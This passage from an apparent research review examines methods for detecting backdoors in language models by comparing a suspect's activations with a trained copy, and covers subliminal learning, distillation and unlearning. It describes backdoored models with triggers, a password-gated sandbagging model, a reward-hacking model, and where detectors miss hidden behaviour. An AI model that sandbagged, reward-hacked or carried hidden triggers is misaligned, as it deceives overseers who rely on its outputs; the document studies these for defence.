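There may be a simpler explanation. The suspect was trained on perhaps a few hundred near-misses and the copy on few or none, so the suspect's activations on these subjects could have shifted without any test for a trigger. Training a suspect on the near-misses but not the triggers would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper has no such control. The evidence from the other neighbouring group, obsession with a fictional franchise, is also weaker. Its score is 2.74 in the main text but 3.01 and 5.01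 in the appendices, and if scores were normally distributed, one or two of the 518 groups would exceed 2.74 by chance.

The difference between the models appeared before the backdoor worked reliably. Within the first few dozen steps of the suspect's training, the score of a neighbouring group passed 1.645, while the suspect still produced the behaviour on many prompts that should not have triggered it.

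### Why a good match can leave the trigger uncopied

A single linear layer shows how training can succeed on every ordinary prompt and teach the copy nothing about the trigger. Suppose the copy starts with weights $W_0$ and the suspect has weights

$$W_s=W_0+B+uv^{\top}.$$

Here $B$ is the change that affects ordinary prompts, $v$ is a unit vector for the direction in which inputs contain the trigger, and $u$ is what the suspect adds to its activation when the trigger is present. Assume that ordinary inputs have no component along $v$, and that $Bv=0$. For an input $x$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the copy's weights $W$ is

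$$2(W-W_s)\,xx^{\top}.$$

This gradient times $v$ is zero whenever $x$ is perpendicular to $v$, so no training step changes the copy's response to $v$. Training can bring the error to zero on every ordinary input, but on an input with a component $a$ along $v$, the error remains $a\lVert u\rVert$ however long training lasts.

Now suppose the rest of the network produces the hidden behaviour only if $a$ is above 0.5. An input with $a=1$ has the full error and triggers the behaviour, while an input with $a=0.2$ has a fifth of the error and gets a normal response. The same happens in the Harry Potter example, where a related topic changes the activations but doesn't produce a quotation.

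Real prompts probably have a small component along the trigger's direction. If that component varies around zero with a typical size of 0.01, plain gradient descent learns $u$ about 10,000 times as slowly as it would from inputs with a component of about 1, because the gradient contains the component squared. The copy would eventually learn the backdoor, but only after far more training than it needs to match the original well on ordinary prompts.

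The experiments fit this account. Haselhorst and colleagues varied the matching data from 3,000 to 30,000 prompts. The scores of the groups they followed typically rose over the first few thousand prompts and then levelled off. A few fell slightly after 10,000 prompts, but all stayed well above the threshold.

How the copy is matched to the suspect seems to matter more than the amount of data. The researchers briefly tried teacher forcing at every layer, which presumably means giving each layer of the copy the suspect's own activation as input, so that each layer has to match by itself. The error on ordinary prompts fell a lot, but so did the signal from the backdoor. The researchers have given no figures for either drop.

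The stricter match may have copied part of the hidden computation, since a layer that reproduces the suspect's layer on many inputs may also do so on new ones. Alternatively, if the copy also received the suspect's activations during scoring, differences could not have built up across layers, and the signal would shrink even if the copy had learned nothing more about the backdoor.

### Twelve suspects

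Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models. Seven were published models that other groups had either trained to misbehave or released for general use, and another had learned to cheat on coding tests. The table gives z-scores based on cosine distance for prompts that contain the trigger or sensitive topic and for near-miss prompts.

| Suspect | Trigger or topic | Trigger prompts | Near-misses |
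|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Openly racist messages | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Acute emotional distress | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A claimed federal job together with a policy question | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | A fixed deployment tag | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| BEEAR model 5 | Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.10 | 33.22 |
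| Llama 2 7B, trojan 3 | A memorised string | 64.64 | 8.23 |
| Llama 2 7B, trojan 5 | A memorised string | 95.06 | 5.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | A password that stops the sandbagging | 26.25 | 3.35 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Details of automatic grading | 22.45 | 8.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Politically sensitive topics in China | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Politically sensitive topics in China | 0.85 | −0.27 |

Trigger prompts scored higher than near-misses for every suspect, but the size of a score doesn't show whether the behaviour will appear. The near-misses for the *Romeo and Juliet* backdoor scored 33.22, higher than the trigger prompts for eight other suspects. For the suspect with a two-part trigger, prompts about education policy scored 3.14 and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01, although neither part alone reliably sets off the behaviour.

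In the sandbagging test, the password turns the hidden behaviour off. The Gemma model answers multiple-choice questions competently when the prompt contains the password and little better than chance otherwise. The score of 26.25 comes from prompts with the password, so it measures the difference between the models when the suspect is performing well. Plain multiple-choice questions, on which the suspect sandbags, scored 12.74. An auditor can easily include such questions without knowing the password.

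The score of 12.74 shows that the suspect processes multiple-choice questions differently from the copy, but not that its answers are worse. Finetuning that improved a model's answers to such questions could also produce a high score. To establish sandbagging, the auditor would still need evidence that the suspect can do better, such as better answers when the questions are asked another way.

For the Qwen censorship test, the suspect was the ordinary chat model, and the copy started from the base model, which had not had chat training. The group on politically sensitive topics in China ranked first of the 518, with a score of 5.01 in the main results and 3.60 in the appendix on individual models. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the base and chat versions of Llama 2, the same group scored below average. The difference therefore seems specific to Qwen's later training, but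 Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show whether anyone installed it deliberately.

The DeepSeek result is hard to distinguish from chance. Its score of 0.85 is below the threshold of 1.645, and its score based on Euclidean distance, 1.76, is only just above it. The researchers also measured how near the top each ranking placed the relevant groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek's ranking scored 0.22, about one standard deviation above the average for random rankings (0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.05).

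### High scores without a hidden behaviour

The method also needs a control without a backdoor. When a reader asked for one, the researchers trained a model in the same way as their backdoored ones but without any backdoor data, and then trained a copy of it. The distances between these two models were lower overall than for the four backdoored Qwen models. The four highest-scoring groups had no clear theme, and their z-scores were about as high as one would expect by chance for the top scores among more than 500 groups.

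They then trained a second copy on different ordinary prompts. Three of the four groups scored noticeably lower, which suggests much of their original score was noise. But the score rose sharply for a group in which users claim another AI had given a full answer. The researchers suspect that some of the persistent high scores reflect real effects of the ordinary finetuning data. An auditor would therefore do better to look for related groups that score highly against several copies than to rely on one high score. So far, this control covers only one clean model.

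Unusual but harmless text can also score highly. In another experiment, the Harry Potter suspect generated 512 short texts without a request. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it ranked second by Euclidean distance, with a z-score of 7.40. A bare number ranked first and an arithmetic statement third, so an auditor looking only at scores would have started with the number.

Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether some groups score highly for every suspect, by comparing each suspect's ranking with the groups relevant to the others. Each of the ten suspects' rankings in this test fitted its own relevant groups better than chance, and most did not fit the other suspects' groups. The *Romeo and Juliet* backdoor was an exception, because its own ranking fitted its relevant groups less well (0.48) than the rankings from the deployment-tag suspect (0.68) and one of the memorised-string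 suspects (0.67).

This is probably because these models and their copies respond differently to harmful requests in general, which is useful to know but isn't specific evidence of a *Romeo and Juliet* trigger. The OLMo suspect has a similar problem. Its finetuning concentrated on coding tasks with automatic grading, so a high score on prompts about grading may reflect the subject matter of the training as much as the reward hacking it produced. The researchers acknowledge this.

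### The copy's own outputs

The paper doesn't report, in its main results or its eight appendices, what a copy writes when it receives a trigger. The copy's lack of the hidden behaviour is therefore inferred from its activations and training. This inference is reasonable because the copy of the Harry Potter suspect started from a model without the backdoor and trained on ordinary prompts. But two models can have different activations and the same outputs, as a rotated model shows. Giving the copies the trigger prompts and reading their responses would test the inference.

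They also don't report how closely the copy's output probabilities match the suspect's on ordinary prompts. For the backdoored Qwen models, these probabilities could differ slightly even if the activations matched perfectly, because the suspect's finetuning may have changed its unembedding while the copy keeps the original one.

Comparing outputs would also be a useful baseline for the detection method. An auditor could calculate the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at the final prompt token, without generating any text. The divergence would probably be large on a prompt that immediately produces a Voldemort quotation, but on a Harry Potter question with a normal answer it might be close to zero while the activations still differ. If so, activations would be better than outputs for finding prompts close to a trigger, but the paper doesn't test this.

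Because the copy lacks the hidden behaviour, the researchers have suggested replacing the suspect's activations at the last prompt token with the copy's, to stop the behaviour from starting. Replacing the activations at one token may not be enough, since later tokens could still attend to the trigger in the prompt through the suspect's original activations. Testing this would show more directly whether the activation difference causes the behaviour.

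### Traces of finetuning in unrelated text

The detection method assumes that ordinary prompts teach the copy almost nothing about the hidden behaviour. But finetuning on a narrow subject can change a model's activations on all kinds of text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) measured this by running finetuned models and their originals on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text. For each of the first five token positions, it averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations over all the texts.

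These averages would contain no information about the subject of the finetuning if finetuning had changed the model's activations only on that subject. The researchers translated each average into tokens using Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats words and records which token the model predicts next. For a model finetuned on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "options". The researchers also added the average difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests, and the answers came to resemble the finetuning data.

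To measure how informative these traces were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, had learned in finetuning. The finetuning had taught the models false facts, harmful advice or a secret word for a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. With the traces and five prompts to each pair of models, the agent identified the broad subject of the finetuning for 91% of the models. With the traces but no prompts, it identified 82%. The best agent without the traces identified 39%, even with 50 prompts.

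The weights can contain traces too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that one of a trigger's tokens can often be read from the weights without running the model. A narrowly finetuned model can therefore look abnormal even without its special inputs.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that subject on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this in three finetuned models. They took the average difference between the finetuned and original models' activations, and replaced the finetuned model's component in that direction with the original model's. This made all three models worse at predicting their finetuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

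Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data largely removed the traces. Even one unrelated example for every ten finetuning examples reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts, the agents' average grades stayed at or below 2 out of 5. The mixing sometimes made the models learn the intended false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

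This limits how far the finding applies to the Harry Potter suspect and the three other backdoored Qwen models. Their finetuning data contained nine ordinary examples for every backdoor-related one, so their traces on ordinary text are probably weak. Some of the published suspects may have had narrower training and stronger traces, but neither team measured this.

A trace of the behaviour on ordinary text also doesn't necessarily teach the copy the behaviour. If the suspect adds nearly the same vector to its activations on every prompt, matching will teach the copy to add it too. In the linear example, that vector would be separate from $uv^{\top}$, the part that responds to the trigger, so the copy could learn the vector without learning $uv^{\top}$. The high scores on trigger prompts show that the copies had not reproduced the suspects' activations on those prompts.

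The copy might still pick up some of the original's bias towards its finetuning subject along with the trace, since adding the vector changes what a model writes. Copying a narrowly finetuned model could therefore produce a model that favours the same subject but lacks the original's conditional behaviour. Testing this would require measuring the trace and the outputs in the same copy, before and after matching.

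### What a low score can miss

The strongest results depend on having the trigger or something close to it. The two trojan models respond to memorised strings, and prompts containing the exact string scored 64.64 and 95.06. An auditor who doesn't know the string can't generate those prompts, and there are no related phrases to try. But requests for help with crimes or weapons scored between about 3.6 and 6.1, which suggests that something had altered the models' refusals. This evidence is less clear than for the Qwen models because the copies started from Llama 2's chat model, which had gone through different training. The copies' average cosine distance on the 518 groups was about 0.025, 15 times that of the Harry Potter copy.

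Scoring prompts in groups can also hide a trigger. If one prompt in a group of ten scored 7.73, as the emotional-distress triggers did, and the others were average, the group would score only about 0.8. A single Harry Potter trigger would still raise its group's score to about 20.

The method scores the last token of the prompt, so it can't detect a computation that begins only after the response has started. Suppose a model writes several hundred lines of normal code and then inserts a security flaw after writing a particular function name. No information about that name is available at the final prompt token. Haselhorst and colleagues obtained high scores for models that start misbehaving several tokens into a response, but in those cases the prompt already contains the trigger.

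The choice of starting model also matters. The researchers repeated two of the Qwen tests with a copy that started from Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's activation width and vocabulary differ from Qwen's, so they added a learned map between the two models and matched only one layer, about three quarters of the way through each. The trigger scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4. Hardly any relevant groups remained in the top ten, so an auditor would have struggled to find the trigger from the neighbouring prompts.

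All 12 suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the main results come from single training runs. The tests did not include larger models, mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), or models that write long reasoning before they answer. In a preliminary test on the Harry Potter suspect alone, attempts to hide the backdoor from the method also made the backdoor less reliable. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

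A low score can also mean that both models have the behaviour. If the suspect and the public starting model censor the same topic, their activations may agree on it, and the comparison will show nothing unusual. If only the starting model censors the topic, an uncensored suspect can get a high score. The copy can also learn a behaviour during matching if ordinary prompts often produce it, which lowers the activation error and hides the behaviour from the comparison.

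A suspect model and its copy are more likely to share a backdoor if it comes from pretraining, because every model finetuned from the same base can inherit it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that if such backdoors operate through a model's normal components, detectors that look for unusual activations can miss them. Comparing the suspect with a copy made from a clean base might avoid part of this problem. For instance, a Latin trigger would activate the suspect's French-language components but not the copy's. A copy made from the same poisoned base would respond to the trigger as the suspect does.

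## What training on outputs alone passes on

In some experiments, student models trained only on another model's outputs acquired traits that a reader could not find anywhere in the training text. In others, the students copied the model's visible behaviour but did not acquire an ability that the model still had and no longer showed. Which result occurs depends largely on the student's starting weights.

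### A preference for wolves, learned from numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that have nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and other open models:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves an animal and thinks about it all the time.
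2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, until 10,000 valid answers remain.
4. The student, which is the same model without the special system prompt, trains on these answers with ordinary finetuning.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 questions with 100 answers each, and count the answers that name the teacher's animal.

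Before training, 8.9% of the answers named wolves. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the share was 9.1% with a rank-4 LoRA correction, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. These students had Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. With a system prompt that named ChatGPT instead, the share reached 97.9%, but it fell to 0.9% when the same student was tested with Qwen's default prompt. The preference was tied to the context in which the student was trained on the numbers. For cats and eagles, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect.

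A biased teacher's numbers must differ from those of an ordinary model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the difference lies in how often each number occurs. They counted the first number in each of the teacher's answers, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number independently from those counts. Training on these sequences transferred 40% to 92% as much of the bias as training on the teacher's own answers in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and 5% to 36% as much in OLMo models with about one billion. Earlier researchers, working with larger chat models, lost most of the effect when they shuffled the numbers across a teacher's answers, so the order of the numbers probably matters more than their frequency in those models.

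### The theorem on one small gradient step

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a student can move towards its teacher's trait whatever text it trains on. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small gradient step on its loss $L_T$, such as one that rewards naming wolves. The teacher's weights become $\theta_0+\varepsilon d$, where $d=-\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$.

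Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the student's training text with respect to the weights, evaluated at $\theta_0$. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about $\varepsilon Jd$. If the student minimises half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$\Delta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}Jd .$$

The overlap between this step and the teacher's direction is

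$$d\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert Jd\rVert^{2}\ge 0 .$$

Because $d$ is the negative gradient of $L_T$, the student's value of $L_T$ changes by about $-\eta\varepsilon\lVert Jd\rVert^2$. This value falls whenever the teacher's step changed the outputs on the training text, even if that text consists of numbers. Training on the teacher's token probabilities with cross-entropy inserts a matrix with no negative eigenvalues between $J^{\top}$ and $J$, so the overlap still can't be negative. With sampled text, the same is true on average, as long as no filter changed which samples the student is trained on.

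A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Its preference for wolves is $a$, its output on number prompts is $a+b$, and both weights start at zero. The teacher's training raises $a$ to 0.1, so the teacher's number output also rises to 0.1. Training a student only on that output raises both of the student's weights equally until they reach 0.05, where its number output matches the teacher's exactly. The student has then acquired half the teacher's preference for wolves.

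A different student might have the number output $b-a$. It reaches 0.1 with $a=-0.05$ and $b=0.05$, so its preference for wolves falls even though its outputs on numbers match the teacher's just as well. In a real network, $J$ depends on the weights, so two models with different weights respond differently to the same training text, and the overlap can have either sign.

The proof assumes identical starting weights, a small step by each model and a teacher whose step follows the gradient of $L_T$. It does not give a minimum size for the effect. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the result as local to the shared starting point, with no guarantee for a whole training run. A larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but it can also move the teacher too far away for the student's later steps to follow. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) finds that the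 alignment also weakens when the student imitates only a few outputs of a wide network.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. Their network had ten logits for classifying handwritten digits and three extra logits with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the ten digit logits. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the teacher's three extra logits, on images of random noise. Over 100 repetitions, the student's accuracy on real digits averaged 55%, compared with 10% for guessing.

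The gradients for matching the three logits and for classifying digits were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But the similarity was positive on about 78% of steps, and the small effects added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the match on the three logits did not visibly change. Two students with equally low output losses can therefore differ completely in what else they have learned.

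### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required teacher and student to share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same for the skill of counting letters. In one set-up, a Qwen student trained on text from a more skilled Qwen teacher reached 59.8% accuracy, 32.5 points above the base model. A student from another family, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

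Other experiments have found weak transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was prompted to love cats and wrote one million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on these sequences named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama 3.1 8B student trained on the same sequences named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run, but smaller experiments with two runs showed the same gap.

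Tang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They trained many students with different settings and counted those with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student had. The last column gives the median increase, in percentage points, in the probability those students assigned to the animal's name.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
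|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different training corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same training corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
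| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

"Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining. Only the same-model pairs meet the theorem's condition, because pretraining on different data gives two models different weights even if they started with the same ones. Every row showed more transfer than chance, so transfer does not require identical weights, but they make it much larger. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, while OLMo's language modelling barely got worse.

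Researchers disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they finetuned all the weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with seven or eight billion parameters. However, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with full finetuning in Pythia-160M, so LoRA is not always necessary. Their models were far smaller, which may explain the difference.

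### Sampled text and full probabilities

Sampled text and logits are both outputs, but they can pass on different things. Tang and colleagues also trained students on a teacher's full token probabilities for text the students had generated. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In a comparison of four pretraining conditions, students that shared a base model with their teacher had no consistent advantage.

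Much of this transfer was visible in the teacher's outputs. The text mentioned no bears, but the teacher gave "bear" a probability at every position. When the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer within the same model fell sharply, though some remained, and transfer between Pythia-160M and the larger Pythia-410M almost disappeared.

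*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared training students on a teacher's text with training them on its logits, for two traits. In one experiment the teacher had trained on benchmark questions, and in the other it had a backdoor that made it refuse requests containing a trigger. The students trained on number sequences or on answers to ordinary instructions, without any backdoor examples. The table shows how often they refused when the trigger was present, averaged over four students.

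| Training | Number sequences | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Teacher's text | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Teacher's logits | 5.0% | 57.5% |

The highest rate was 85.5%, for a student the same size as its teacher. This result shows that matching outputs on ordinary prompts can pass on a backdoor, whereas Haselhorst and colleagues' activation-matched copies appeared not to acquire their originals' hidden behaviours. The two cases are not directly comparable. The words in Mansurov and colleagues' trigger were common in the training text, so the students may have been trained on slight shifts in the teacher's probabilities caused by parts of the trigger. These figures are also for the best of four triggers.

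Benchmark knowledge passed through text more easily than backdoors did. On science questions from ARC-Challenge, the smaller Qwen student scored 56.3% after training on number sequences from a teacher trained on ARC's training questions, and 47.4% after training on sequences from a clean teacher. On GPQA, a harder science test, the difference was 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that broad knowledge changes the teacher's probabilities at many positions, while a backdoor barely changes them when the trigger is absent.

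### Suppression without the ability behind it

Training on outputs can fail to pass on some of what the reference model contains, even though subliminal learning passes on more than a reader can see in the data. The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, which trains a model to lose an unwanted capability while keeping the others. Current methods mostly suppress the capability, so the model performs badly when tested, but someone can restore the capability with little effort.

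Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first asked whether perfect outputs would solve this problem. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on one billion tokens of English and one billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the capability to remove. They also trained an "oracle" with the same architecture on the English text alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's token probabilities on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

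The KL divergence from the oracle fell close to zero for both students. But the student that started as the bilingual model regained Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never learned any before. The same happened in arithmetic, where the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. In both experiments, the near-perfect match in outputs did not show how much ability the student retained.

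A developer rarely has such an oracle, so Lee and colleagues repeated the second step with ordinary unlearned models as teachers, using three unlearning methods. Two train on outputs. The third, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains on activations. It pushes activations on unwanted text towards a random direction and uses squared error to keep activations on other text near the original model's. All three methods left models that relearned quickly, so suppression through activations was no more permanent than suppression through outputs.

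Training a fresh student on each unlearned model's outputs made the capability much harder to restore, and in some cases nearly as hard as in a model retrained on filtered data. The benefit depended on the teacher. In arithmetic, the best teacher solved 80% of the wanted problems and 1.3% of the unwanted ones. The RMU teacher solved 62% and 6.8%, and the unwanted capability was easier to restore in its student than in the others.

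Lee and colleagues show most of these differences as curves. For a cheaper version of the method, they also report a score,

$$R=\frac{P_{\text{student}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}} ,$$

where $P$ is performance on the removed capability after an attempt to restore it. A score of 0 means that restoration was as easy as in the unlearned teacher. A score of 1 means that it was as hard as in a model retrained without the unwanted data.

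The cheaper version starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of random weights:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N ,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. With $\alpha=0$ the student keeps the teacher's weights, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ it starts from scratch. The score rose with $\alpha$, roughly in a straight line for Korean. For arithmetic, the improvement became meaningful only at 0.55 and above. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels.

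The result was less impressive on a larger pretrained model, Gemma 2 2B. Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, using $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise. The knowledge became harder to restore, but accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 4.88 points, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. They suspect that the student trained for too short a time, on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

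### How starting weights explain both results

Output training changes the weights only as much as needed to reduce the output loss, so anything else in the starting weights can survive. Suppose a model's ability to write Korean is the product $cg$, where $c$ is its knowledge of Korean and $g$ is a gate that lets the knowledge reach the output. Let $c=10$ and $g=0.1$, which gives a product of 1. If the training target is 0, the gradient for the gate is 100 times the gradient for the knowledge. Gradient descent therefore brings $g$ almost to zero but leaves $c$ at almost exactly 10, and the small change of raising $g$ back to 0.1 restores the ability.

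A fresh student starts with both $c$ and $g$ near zero. The unlearned model's outputs show no Korean ability, so training on them does not push the student to develop it. To restore the ability, someone would have to supply the knowledge as well as open the gate.

In subliminal learning, the student also keeps the links in its starting weights between its preferences and its outputs on numbers. Because the teacher has the same links, training the student to reproduce the teacher's numbers also tends to give it some of the teacher's preference. A student with different starting weights lacks most of those links, but it may share a few with the teacher, as the weak transfer between different models suggests. A fresh student could therefore pick up traces of a suppressed capability, but in Lee and colleagues' experiments with an oracle and with good unlearned teachers, any such traces made little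 difference to relearning.

This matters when a developer chooses a student. Unrelated traits transfer most easily, and old abilities are most likely to survive, when the student is a copy of the teacher's own base model. A newly initialized student avoids much of both problems, but it must learn everything else from scratch.

### Two penalties on the same alignment data

Developers can also use either kind of matching to preserve a model's existing behaviour while it learns something new. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, tested this in two experiments in which training on a narrow task worsens a model's behaviour outside that task. The reference was the model before training. As in BCT, output matching trained the model towards its own earlier behaviour, but it used a small set of examples of good conduct instead of misleading prompts.

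The first penalty adds the KL divergence between the new and original token probabilities on the alignment data:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathbb E_x\bigl[\text{KL}(p^{\theta}\,\Vert\,p^{\text{orig}})\bigr].$$

The second penalty replaces the KL divergence with the squared distance between the two models' activations, averaged over the hidden layers.

A larger $\beta$ preserves more of the original behaviour but makes the task harder to learn. Azarbal and colleagues therefore varied $\beta$ and plotted task performance against alignment to compare the two penalties at the same task gain.

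In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to give harmful medical advice, which usually makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. The aim was to confine the bad behaviour to medicine. The alignment data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and a judge model scored the results. At a given level of task performance, the KL penalty and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, preserved general alignment best, while the activation penalty preserved less of it. Azarbal and colleagues plot the gap but don't report its size as a number.

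The second experiment did not show which of the two penalties worked better. Gemma 2B learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user's proposed answers were always correct. It became better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers. The alignment data showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Both penalties looked promising, but a third method, which removed the part of each task update along the gradient for the alignment data, did best. The uncertainty across six training runs was large, so even this ranking may not hold up.

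The evidence favours the KL penalty in the medical experiment and neither penalty in the other setting. Two possible reasons for the medical result are that the activation penalty's squared error counts every coordinate equally, whether or not it affects the answer, and that the penalty did not correct for activations that grow with depth. Azarbal and colleagues did not test these explanations.

In the medical experiment, the KL penalty also did better than adding the alignment examples to the training data. Adding the 300 examples did not improve general alignment, and giving them more weight improved alignment but made the model worse at the task. Ordinary training on these examples taught the model to imitate particular answers that were not its own, whereas the KL penalty kept the model's probabilities close to their original values at every token.

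The choice of alignment data still limited what any method could protect. In the mathematics experiment, alignment data prevented the model from confirming wrong answers about greatest common divisors only when the examples were about that topic rather than more distant ones.

### Filtering text and inspecting activations

A developer who trains on sampled text can first filter out harmful answers, references to an unwanted trait or anything in the wrong format, and people can check what remains. This protects against a student learning the trait from explicit examples. In subliminal learning, however, students acquired the teacher's preference even from number sequences filtered to remove every word.

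Rewriting the text may not help either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which hidden traits were still passed on through faithful paraphrases, and even through text that contradicted the trait. When training uses full probabilities, a filter on the text also misses the probabilities of words that never appear in it, as in the experiment with bears. A developer can remove those words from the loss, but only after deciding which traits to look for.

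Other defences act during training. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) limited how far a student could move along a direction associated with the trait. This reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of performance on the main task. The method requires a direction for the trait in advance, so it can't protect against a trait that nobody suspects.

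Activation targets are harder to check than text. For each token of a number sequence, Qwen2.5-7B produces 3,584 numbers at every matched layer, and people can't read them directly. Tools such as Patchscope can translate some activations into words, as Minder and colleagues' work on narrowly finetuned models showed, but a trait may be present even if such a tool doesn't find it. The developer can filter the text on which the two models run, but the reference model's activations may be harmful even on harmless text.

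A preference may pass more directly through activations than through outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* explains the effect as the student learning a steering vector, a direction in activation space that produces the trait when added to a model's activations. When the student trains on the teacher's numbers, the gradient has a weak component in that direction. If a system prompt about cats adds a similar vector to the teacher's activations while it writes numbers, activation matching would train the student to reproduce that vector, so the student wouldn't have to infer it from the choice of numbers.

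No published study appears to have trained some language-model students on a teacher's activations and others on its outputs, then compared the unrelated traits they acquire. The nearest study is in computer vision. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compares which of the teacher's implicit properties students inherit through output matching, internal feature matching and contrastive methods. A direct test in language models could use the same number sequences to train three students, one on the text, one on the teacher's probabilities and one on its activations, and then ask each for its favourite animal.
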